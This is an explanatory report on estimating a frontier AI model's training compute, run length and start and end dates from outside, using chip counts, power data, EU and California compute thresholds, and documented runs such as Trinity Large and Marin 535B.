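# Inferring the length and boundaries of a frontier AI training run from outside

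## Power, time and what counts as one training run

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces, by passing data through it on specialised chips. A training run is a period of this computation on one model's weights, from the first update to the last. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and call the total for a model its training compute. Models with among the highest training compute at a given time are called frontier models.

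Outsiders want to know a model's training compute because it is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, and because it depends on scarce resources that can be tracked from a distance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) sets out the argument that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up by tracking their chips and energy, and can predict approximately what a run of a given size will yield. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have also attached legal duties to training compute. Developers of the largest models often don't disclose the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from its components. Some of these, such as the size of a data centre or the type of chip inside, are fairly easy to find out. The time the chips spent on one model is much harder to determine, because the data centre is in use both before the run begins and after it ends.

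### The estimate

The standard estimate is a product of four terms:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × fraction of that speed achieved × active time

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives training compute as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the duration of use in seconds, H is the peak speed in FLOP per second and U is the average utilisation, the fraction of peak speed achieved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, uses the same product in its method notes, *Estimation*.

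Utilisation stays well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives two main causes. Memory supplies data more slowly than the processor can use it, and when many chips share a job, data has to cross a network between them. Epoch puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%.

One of Epoch's worked examples is the image model iGPT-L, whose developers reported about 2,500 V100-days of training. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation the training used 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chip-days are convenient because they combine the number of chips with the time, but a run's length can't be worked out from them alone. For example, 2,500 chip-days could be 25 chips for 100 days or 2,500 chips for one day.

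The estimate also has an energy form, which suits anyone who knows a site's electricity use better than its chip count:

compute = average power × active time × FLOP per joule

A joule is one watt for one second, so the last term is the amount of arithmetic the site does per unit of energy. Epoch estimates a cluster's draw by multiplying the power of each chip by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. For Nvidia's H100, rated at 700 watts, this gives roughly 1,380 watts per chip at the site's connection. The Commission takes the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the site performs about 290 billion FLOP per joule. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours, and on these assumptions performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The power and duration are round figures but realistic, since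 according to Epoch the largest runs now draw more than 100 megawatts and many last longer than 100 days.

Epoch's formula gives the cluster's peak power draw. Average draw is lower, so an analyst converting a real meter reading to compute should use a somewhat higher FLOP per joule. Epoch also finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by about 40% a year, so an analyst who assumes hardware two years too old will understate the compute by nearly half.

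Because the terms multiply, an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion. If the 100-megawatt site ran for 50 days and not 100, the compute was 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the estimate was double the true figure. Uncertainty about utilisation matters less, since Epoch's whole range of 30 to 50% shifts the result by only a quarter either way from the midpoint. Developers sometimes disclose only that training took "months", as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes, and that could mean two or six.

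Epoch's "confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of about 30. The speculative class is mostly models for which Epoch had to assume a credible range for training time and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-4 is in this class because Epoch worked out its training time and chips from second-hand reports.

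### Calendar time, active time and changing clusters

The time in the equation is active time, the days the chips spent training the model. Calendar time, the span from the first update to the last, is longer because machines fail and engineers stop runs to fix problems or change settings. A run that spans 100 days and loses 15 has 85 active days. An outsider who knows only the start and end dates has to reduce the calendar time to estimate the active time.

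Analysts can easily discount for downtime twice. Some published utilisation figures average over the whole span, including stoppages, while others cover only the hours when the run was active. Multiplying active days by a figure that already includes downtime gives too low an estimate, and multiplying calendar days by a figure measured while the run was healthy gives too high a one. The Commission avoids these errors by defining L as the duration of use and U as the average over that same duration. The energy form is less prone to them because stoppages already lower the energy total, though idle servers still draw some power.

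Clusters also grow while a run is under way. When the number of chips changes, a single multiplication no longer works and the estimate becomes a sum:

compute = sum over days of (chips that day × peak speed × fraction achieved that day × active seconds that day)

The Commission prescribes a coarser version of the same method, applying the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and adding the results. Suppose a run uses 20,000 chips for 30 days and 60,000 for the next 30. The total is 2.4 million chip-days. An analyst who knows only the final size of the cluster and multiplies it by 60 days gets 3.6 million, which is 50% too high.

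When a cluster grows during a run, uncertainty about the end date causes a larger error in the chip-day total than the same uncertainty about the start date. In this example, an analyst who misses the first ten days undercounts the run by 200,000 chip-days, or 8% of the total, while one who misses the last ten undercounts it by 600,000, or 25%.

### What happens during training, in order

Before the main run, a developer usually does smaller experimental runs to test designs and settings. The main run begins with pretraining, usually the longest phase, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

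An analyst can sometimes estimate the compute used in pretraining without knowing any dates. For each token, the forward pass through the network takes about two operations per parameter (each weight in the model), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four. This gives the common approximation C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, where C is the total number of operations. Epoch prefers this method where the details are available because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation.

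The approximation can also be used in reverse to estimate a run's length. A model with 450 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs about 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform in 79 active days. Developers who conceal their dates tend to conceal their parameter and token counts too, so the method mostly helps with open models. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation should include only those active parameters.

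Throughout the run, the software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. If hardware fails, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since. A different run can also start from a checkpoint, even months later or at another site.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into something closer to a product. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software updates the weights according to the grades. Producing the attempts can take much of the chip time in RL. This work is inference, the ordinary running of a model, and does not itself change the weights, so an observer who counts only weight updates as training would exclude it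 even though RL cannot happen without it.

Post-training has no natural end. A developer may release a model, later do more RL on a saved checkpoint, and sell the result under a new version number.

### Three boundaries for one model

The phases follow one another and can repeat, so the start and end of "the run" depend on which phases an analyst counts. At least three choices are defensible: pretraining alone, everything up to the end of post-training, or every run on the same line of weights since the first.

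An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A developer pretrains a model on 30,000 H100s from 6 January to 5 April, losing ten of the 90 calendar days to failures. It then does fine-tuning and RL on 20,000 of the chips from 16 April to 4 June, with 40 of the 50 days active. It releases the model in the summer. From 1 September to 20 October it resumes RL from the saved weights on all 30,000 chips, again for 40 active days, and releases an improved version. Utilisation is set at 40% throughout, which is a simplification because RL may well use the chips differently from pretraining.

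| Boundary | Dates | Calendar days | Active days | Chip-days | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 January to 5 April | 90 | 80 | 2.4 million | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| To the end of post-training | 6 January to 4 June | 150 | 120 | 3.2 million | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All runs since the first weights | 6 January to 20 October | 288 | 160 | 4.4 million | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

All the rows are correct. The calendar span more than triples from the top row to the bottom one, but the compute doesn't quite double, because the long chain includes a summer when nobody was training this model. An analyst who reads "trained from January to October" and multiplies 288 days by 30,000 chips gets 3.0 × 10²⁶, about twice the true figure for the whole chain. Calendar span becomes a worse estimate of active time as the boundary widens.

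Published figures for training compute do not all use the same boundary for a training run. Epoch AI's database includes the compute used to pretrain a base model in the total for any model built on it, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. For one analysis of trends in training compute, Epoch excluded models fine-tuned from a base model. Both choices are sensible for comparing pretraining across years, but Epoch's figures and a legal threshold may not cover the same compute.

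### Where the law draws the line

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider has extra duties to assess and reduce risk. The provider may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission explained how it interprets "cumulative" in its 2025 guidelines, which it uses as the basis for enforcing the Act but which do not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

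The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pretraining run, so it excludes small experimental runs before that. It treats everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of one model. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material that another model writes). Discarded samples count too, so a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. The Commission's annex does not name RL among its examples, but under the general rule the attempts a model makes during RL should also count.

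When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the Commission also counts the compute used to produce those weights, so the boundary of a training run can fall before the start of the visible run. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train a "parent" model if the new model only learned from the parent's output, a technique known as distillation.

It also leaves out several things that use the same chips and the same electricity:

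- evaluations and adversarial safety tests
- failed experiments and exploratory research
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts in RL
- repeated calculations that chips perform only to save memory

So the legal figure and the electricity meter reading would differ even with perfect measurement. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%. If every other term were exact, a provider could report 100 days for a run that lasted 70 or 130 and stay within that margin.

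It is unclear whether the autumn RL counts towards the invented model's cumulative compute. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes cumulative compute as covering work done "prior to deployment", which would end the count in June. But the Commission also tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total throughout the model's lifecycle, in case it crosses later. That instruction makes most sense if the autumn RL does count.

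How the autumn run is classified would also depend on who did it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The autumn run used 4.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds a third of 1.1 × 10²⁶ (about 3.6 × 10²⁵). The same 40 active days on the same chips would count as a further stage of one model if the original developer did the work, but would make an outside company the provider of a modified model.

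Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it. Because companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to make the estimate before pretraining starts, so a notice may precede the first weight update. The notice must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and describe the method. It does not have to include start and end dates, though a provider that used the chip-time formula would presumably reveal a duration. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

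California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the threshold is more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and the law explicitly counts any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification together with the original training run.

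The invented model's 30,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation, pass the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days, so the run's exact length does not matter for that threshold. The largest clusters pass it in hours or a few days. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

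For the California threshold, the outcome depends on the run's length and boundary. At 40% utilisation, pretraining alone leaves the model under 10²⁶, and it crosses about 26 active days into post-training. At 50%, pretraining alone just crosses the line, and at 30% the model does not cross until the autumn run. To tell whether the law covers this model, an outsider would need the right boundary, the right dates and a reasonable estimate of utilisation. The drafters seem to have recognised this difficulty. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes, among the law's considerations, the "external verifiability" of determining whether a person or model is covered.

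### Three observers

How much of this an outsider can reconstruct depends on where that outsider stands. Three positions recur in the sections that follow.

A public analyst works from sources anyone can obtain, such as announcements, satellite images, planning records, press reports, job advertisements and release dates. For the invented model, the analyst might learn the rough size of the site, the type of chip and the date of the summer release. That is enough to make a fair estimate of the compute per day and to set a latest possible end date for the first version's training, but it gives little evidence of when training started.

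A grid or utility insider has the site's electricity record, normally as interval data (averages over fixed periods such as 15 minutes or an hour). Pretraining on 30,000 H100s would draw about 41 megawatts at most. If the site does nothing else, the insider can read off the start in January, the dips when hardware failed and the drop in April. But in April the developer moves to 20,000 chips, and if it gives the other 10,000 another job, the load barely changes and the record doesn't show when pretraining ended. This is common, since Epoch estimates that AI power currently divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. A single utility may also have records for only part of a run, since Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data centre campuses.

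The third observer is a verifier with its own meter, such as an inspector under an agreement between states. The verifier can choose how often to sample and where to attach the meter, perhaps to the supply for one hall rather than the whole site. Fast sampling can detect the iteration cadence, the roughly once-a-second alternation between calculation and communication in large runs, which doesn't appear in hourly averages. But a meter cannot show which weights the chips are updating. The invented model's autumn run would look much the same whether it continued from the summer's checkpoint or belonged to another model, so a verifier who needs the whole chain would also have to see the developer's records.

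Run dates have become practically important in 2026, as OpenAI has announced pauses in its training and the heads of leading AI companies have talked openly about pacing development. If a company halts RL on its newest model but continues pretraining the next one, whether it has "paused training" depends on how a run is defined. If it uses the idle chips for inference, its electricity records may show no pause. Governments have an interest in checking claims of a pause independently. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a plan, launched by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 more countries, for a global AI safety monitor. To confirm that a run had stopped or stayed under an agreed size, such a body would need the run's start and end dates and a rule for which phases count as part of it.

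## How long documented runs have lasted

An observer who knows nothing about a run's dates can still estimate its length from how long similar runs took. Statisticians call such a starting estimate a prior and revise it as evidence comes in. For pretraining large language models, the documented runs give a prior of roughly 90 days. But few runs are documented, and they include hardly any of the closed models that people most want to know about in 2026.

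### Durations in Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI has compiled training times for well over a hundred notable models published between June 2010 and July 2025. The table shows nine of the language models. Its last column is the compute divided by the number of days.

| Model | Developer | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Days | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 2.1 × 10²² |
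| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
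| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

A long run does not necessarily use a lot of compute. Falcon-180B used about 12 times the compute of GPT-3 and took 12 times as long, so it used compute at about the same rate as GPT-3 had three years earlier. Grok 3 used about 17 times the compute of GPT-4 in five fewer days, and all of that increase came from more and faster chips.

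The six models in the table that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP all trained for between 89 and 104 days. That range is narrow for six different developers, but the six figures are not all independent measurements. Epoch does not mark which durations the developers disclosed and which it worked out itself. GPT-4's 95 days is an estimate from second-hand reports, and the figures for the other closed models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large and Grok 3, probably depend on some inference too. If analysts assume about three months whenever they lack better information, some of the agreement comes from that assumption. Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 also fall in the range, at 89 and 92 days, and they are open models, whose developers tend to publish more about training. They give some support for the range, but they are only two runs.

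Many entries look like rounded months. Nine models in the full list have a duration of exactly 30 days and five have exactly 60, and many of these figures were probably converted from "about a month" or "two months". Falcon-180B's 180 days may well come from "six months". Such rounding can make an entry wrong by a week or two in either direction.

The list also gives only one duration per model and does not separate calendar time from active time. The difference is usually small compared with the other uncertainties, since ten lost days in a 90-day run change the compute estimate by only an eighth. Epoch does not specify in the list whether a duration includes post-training, which could matter more.

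The longest entries, both for game-playing systems, need separate treatment. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is listed at 296 days, and DreamerV3 at 272. DreamerV3's compute over that period was about a quarter of what a single V100 chip would perform at 30% utilisation, so the 272 days describes either a very small job that ran for a long time or a total added up over several machines. It does not show how long a company would occupy a large cluster.

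### Two growth rates

Epoch AI finds that run length has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, doubling in a little under four years, across all the notable models in its list except those fine-tuned from a base model. The sample mixes language models with image classifiers, protein models and game-playing models, many of which trained for a few days on a handful of chips.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked only at frontier language models. It used the 38 models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by compute at release and had an estimated training time. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years.

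The 1.4 figure, the natural one to apply to a new frontier model, gives a much longer run than the table does. Epoch projects that run length will reach 8.6 months around May 2027. At growth of 1.4 times a year, that implies about seven and a half months, or some 230 days, for a frontier model published in December 2026. The six largest runs in the table show no growth in duration. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4, and its listed duration is 90 days, compared with 95 for GPT-4, whereas the trend would predict nearly a doubling.

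The trend is probably steep mostly because of the early 2020s, when runs went from two weeks for GPT-3 to three months for GPT-4. Six runs are too few to show that growth has stopped, especially since some of the durations are estimates. Epoch has also written that many of the largest runs now last longer than 100 days, although only one of these six does. Still, an analyst who assumes 230 days for a late-2026 model is extrapolating beyond what the published durations for large language models support.

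The interval of 1.3 to 1.5 expresses uncertainty about the average growth rate. It is not a range for individual runs, which vary far more. Among the language models in Epoch's list trained with at least 10²⁴ FLOP, the shortest run took 21 days (a production run that ByteDance described in 2024) and the longest took 180 days.

Both samples also leave out every model for which Epoch could not find or estimate a training time. Recent models are more likely to be missing because most frontier developers have become more secretive.

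### Trinity Large

Two runs documented in 2026 provide the detail Epoch's list lacks. One belongs to Arcee AI, a US start-up that releases its models' weights. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, on 17 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. Arcee says the run took 33 days, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that the same pretraining would probably have taken two to three months on Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

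The 33 days don't include a good deal of training. In the team's first few attempts, the software gradually stopped sending tokens to some of the model's "experts" (the sub-networks that make up a mixture-of-experts model), and the model stopped improving. The engineers tried several fixes one at a time, but each helped only for a while. Short of time, they then made six changes at once, including one to the architecture, and this version trained smoothly to the end. Afterwards they did fine-tuning and a short stage of RL on the same cluster. An outside observer would have seen the cluster training for longer than 33 days and would have had trouble telling the abandoned attempts from the successful one.

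Arcee's phrasing suggests that the 33 days are calendar time. Sirovatka and colleagues report recurring chip faults because the B300s were brand new, but also spare machines, fast restarts and an alarm that went off if no training step finished within three minutes. Active time was therefore probably not much below 33 days, though they do not report the total downtime.

Trinity Large is also a useful test of the token method from the previous section, because its active parameter count, token count, chips and duration are all public. Six operations per active parameter per token gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. VentureBeat describes the B300 as roughly twice as fast as the Hopper generation. If each B300 counts as two H100s at 40% utilisation, the cluster should have finished in nine or ten days. It took 33, which means average utilisation was about 11 or 12%.

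Downtime may explain some of the gap, and "twice as fast" is a loose figure, but much of the gap probably comes from the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic per token but still has to move data between chips, so the chips spend more time waiting. Assuming the usual 40%, an analyst who knew the chips and the 33 days would have overestimated the compute by about three and a half times, and one who knew the tokens but not the dates would have underestimated the duration by about the same factor. Many recent open models are mixtures of experts, so Trinity Large is unlikely to be a rare exception.

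### Marin 535B

The other run is unusually open. It is part of Marin, a project to develop language models in public, which began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to a non-profit called Open Athena. While training Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, the team published the plan, the training log and a forecast of the result.

The Marin project received 768 Nvidia GB200 chips on 15 July 2026 and aimed to train the best model it could by December, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). Dial, who led the model's design, allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 days for training and 15 days of buffer.

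Hall wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), dated 3 September, that the run had begun a couple of weeks earlier and would last about three months. That puts the start near 20 August, give or take several days. A day before Hall's post, Open Athena wrote in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that pretraining would finish on 1 December. It finished on 5 November, about 77 days after it began and nearly four weeks early.

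An analyst who relied on the announcement would have estimated 103 days, a third too long. Adding Dial's 80 days and 15 days of buffer to the start date gives 23 November, so the public date seems to have included the safety margin. The team may also have sped up the run. Partway through the run, it changed how the chips exchanged data, and before the launch it had asked how much faster it could make the run once it was under way. A developer's planned end date is best read as a late estimate when the developer has a deadline to meet. Other developers may be less cautious, and a run that goes badly can exceed any buffer.

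The start of a run is equally easy to get wrong. Dial describes using the hardware as heavily as possible in the month before launch to find faults while they were still easy to fix. From outside, the cluster would have looked busy during this testing. An observer who counted from the delivery of the chips to the end of pretraining would have got 113 days, almost 50% longer than the actual run.

Once the run had started, calendar time and active time were probably close. Hall wrote that the system recovered from hardware failures by itself and that the team had not needed to set up a pager for on-call engineers. He contrasted this with an earlier Marin model, trained on borrowed chips that could be withdrawn at any time, which "somehow limped across the finish line".

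The boundaries of the two runs differ slightly. Marin's 18 trillion tokens include two stages in which the team extended the model's context window. Arcee's team did the equivalent work after pretraining finished, so the 33 days may not cover it. Both runs used far less compute than frontier runs. By the token method, Marin's model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the same as PaLM in 2022 and less than a hundredth of Epoch's figure for Grok 3.

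### Why waiting can beat training for longer

Developers could in principle train for a year or two. Epoch argues that they shouldn't, based on a calculation of opportunity cost that gives the 8.6 months mentioned above.

A developer with a fixed budget and deadline gets the longest possible run by starting now, but must use today's chips and algorithms. If it waits, the run is shorter, but its money buys chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms get more learning out of each operation.

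Call the run length L, the time until the deadline T, and the combined rate of improvement g. The developer starts at time T − L, so the training it gets done is proportional to

L × e^(g(T − L))

Starting a run a day earlier adds a day of training but means using slightly worse technology. The proportional loss from the worse technology is always the same, while the proportional gain from the extra day shrinks as the run gets longer. The two balance when L = 1/g, where L is the length of the run and g is the rate at which the technology improves. Beyond that length, it is better to wait.

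Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year (interval 2 to 6) and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year (1.25 to 1.47). Together, these give about a fourfold improvement a year, or a continuous rate of g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. So L = 1/g ≈ 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months.

With a deadline two years away, the options look like this. The last column counts one month of training with today's technology as 1.

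| Run length (months) | Months of waiting first | Efficiency at the start | Training achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 18 | 6 | 2.0 | 36 |
| 12 | 12 | 4.1 | 49 |
| 8.6 | 15.4 | 6.0 | 52 |
| 6 | 18 | 8.2 | 49 |
| 3 | 21 | 11.6 | 35 |

A run of six months or a year gets within about 6% of the best result, which comes at 8.6 months, so developers would not notice a sharp limit there. An 18-month run falls 30% short. The three-month runs common in practice also fall about a third short of what the developer could have achieved, which suggests that developers want something other than the most training for their money, most obviously an early release.

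The low ceiling depends almost entirely on algorithmic progress. With hardware progress alone, the ceiling would be more than three years. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, the ceiling is about 12 months when algorithms improve twofold a year and under six months when they improve sixfold. Accounting for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch estimates a ceiling of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It estimates that the 1.4 trend in run length will reach the ceiling between August 2025 and September 2029, with a median of May 2027. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so if run length stops growing, developers will need to use more chips or accept slower growth in compute.

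Similar reasoning does occur in practice. Atkins's point about the older chips was that a new generation would have arrived by the time a Hopper run finished. Dial recalls that the Marin team asked every week whether another week of tuning the software would give a better model by December than launching immediately. The team faced Epoch's trade-off with a real deadline, although it was deciding how many weeks to spend on engineering and its hardware was already fixed.

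### Objections to the ceiling

In 2023, researchers tested an earlier version of the calculation against 95 past runs, the usable ones in a dataset of 746. The longest run had lasted six months, which refuted the strictest version of the ceiling but not the looser ones. The strictest version allowed for growing budgets as well as better technology, and its limit was 5.4 months.

Developers' behaviour matched the calculation less well. They should have been using the newest and best-value chips, but on average they used chips about two and a half years old, which gave roughly half the available performance per dollar. Long runs should also have used worse chips than short runs in the same year, since they had to start earlier. The researchers found this pattern only in 2016, for which they had four runs. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told them that hardware improves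 in jumps that are too unpredictable to plan a run around.

The researchers also objected to the calculation in principle. New chips come out every year or two, so most runs end before a better chip arrives, and delaying the start by a few weeks doesn't provide better hardware. Chips also keep their value after a run ends. The researchers were more than 95% confident that the calculation did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, but they accepted its upper limits as plausible. Using the data alone, they roughly estimated that runs before 2030 would not last much longer than six months.

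Epoch has largely conceded the point about developers' behaviour. It replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that an upper bound of about a year should still roughly hold while technology improves at recent rates. This is a reasonable defence of the upper bound. A developer in a hurry will choose a shorter run than the formula recommends, and so will one that can reuse its chips afterwards, because buying a large cluster for a short run is then less wasteful.

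Epoch AI no longer includes budget growth in its main estimate, reasoning that developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress. It acknowledges that real progress comes in steps but does not expect this to change the conclusion much.

The same flexibility weakens the ceiling, though the critics didn't press this point. If a developer can adopt improvements during a run, it loses less by starting early than the formula assumes. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Arcee's team developed a better way of mixing documents while pretraining Trinity Large and switched to it for the last phase, and that a software update late in the run made it about 5% faster. Developers can't easily replace a model's architecture halfway through, so the ceiling doesn't disappear, but the true figure could be well above 8.6 months for a developer that keeps improving a run. OpenAI Five's run lasted 296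 days, nearly ten months, which is over the central estimate but within Epoch's interval. The calculation also assumes each model is trained from scratch, and it puts no limit on how long a developer can keep doing RL on saved weights.

### Using the record for a closed model

Epoch's list has 12 language models trained with at least 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding Trinity Large and Marin's model makes 14. The median run lasted about 90 days, ten of the 14 lasted between 33 and 104 days, and the shortest and longest lasted 21 and 180 days. An analyst with no other information could reasonably use a central estimate of 90 days and a range of 30 to 180 days for the pretraining of a large closed model in late 2026.

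I wouldn't call that range conservative.

The newest closed model among the 14 is Grok 3, which came out almost two years before December 2026, and the developers of the largest models since then have mostly not disclosed their training times. The missing runs could be longer than the recorded ones, as Epoch's 1.4 trend would predict. They could also be shorter, since faster chips cut Trinity Large's training to about a month and competitive pressure gives companies reasons to use more hardware to finish sooner. The published durations don't show which effect is stronger. If an analyst has specific grounds to suspect a long run, the trend's figure of 230 days is a sensible upper estimate, and anything much beyond 14 months would need strong evidence.

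An analyst who assumes a run lasted 90 days when it could have lasted anywhere from 30 to 180 may estimate three times the true compute or only half of it. Uncertainty about duration alone therefore uses up the whole factor of 3 that Epoch allows for its "confident" estimates.

The prior also gives only a length, so an analyst needs at least one boundary from another source to date a run. If the analyst learns that pretraining ended on 1 October, durations of 33 to 104 days put the start between 19 June and 29 August. The analyst needs evidence about the run itself to narrow that ten-week window.

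## What a power meter can show about a run's start and end

Based on documented runs, a closed model's pretraining could have taken anywhere from about 30 to 180 days. A utility with the site's electricity records, or a verifier with a meter on the right cable, can narrow this range a great deal. Large training jobs raise and lower a site's load abruptly and make it pulse while they run, and a good enough meter can time those changes to within minutes. Matching each change to the start or end of a particular run is harder.

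### The trace from loading to shutdown

Before a job begins training, software starts on every machine, the machines connect to each other, and the weights load into the chips' memory. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026), Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues measured 131 training runs on 8 to 32 Nvidia H200 chips, reading the power every five seconds. They divided each trace into warm-up, start-up and training phases and took their figures from the training phase alone. Within that phase, they averaged only the highest tenth of the readings, to exclude evaluations (tests of the model during training) and checkpoints.

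Power rises almost immediately when a run's computation starts. In *EasyRider*, a Stanford University design for protecting the grid from training loads, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) report that chips can swing between idle and peak power within milliseconds at start-up and shutdown. A large cluster's load can drop by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second.

Once training is under way, the load rises and falls repeatedly. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the two phases of each iteration. Every chip first calculates on its own share of the data, which takes a lot of power, and then all the chips exchange results, which takes much less. An H100's draw falls by about 80% when it stops calculating. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts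 while communicating.

Longer dips interrupt the pulse when the software saves a checkpoint. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a measured trace in which chip power stays level during training and drops quickly at each save. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses a run on 504 Nvidia B200 chips in late 2025, counts 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or about one every two and a half hours. Clearing out unused memory has a similar effect. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) attributes regular dips in throughput to both causes in the training of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 2,048 chips.

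Failures leave deeper and longer gaps in power draw. Because the chips depend on one another, a single failed chip forces the whole job to restart. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports this for a 480-chip run that had hardware trouble almost every week. Larger jobs fail far more often. According to *MoFa* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 405B ran on 16,384 H100s and failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Epoch lists the run at 89 days, so the count presumably covers only part of it. On the B200 cluster, the median interval between automatic retries was 11 minutes. Only a third of the 12 chains of retries succeeded, and the median downtime with automatic recovery was 1.9 hours.

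How much of this appears in a utility's interval data depends on the length of the interval. The invented site from earlier has 30,000 H100s and draws about 41 megawatts. If a failure cut that load by 80% for 11 minutes, a 15-minute reading that contained the whole outage would fall to about 17 megawatts, while an hourly reading would fall only to about 35. A checkpoint lasting half a minute would lower the 15-minute reading by less than 3%. The utility's record of a run therefore shows a high, steady load with dips where the job failed.

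On a power meter, the shutdown at the end of a run initially looks just like a failure. An observer can tell them apart only by waiting to see whether the run restarts.

### Detecting the cadence at the site's meter

Interval data show how much electricity a site uses but not what it uses the electricity for, and a site full of chips running inference also has a high load. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look instead for the cadence of training iterations. Measurements from real training sites are proprietary, so they simulated a site with a model of training power that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability.

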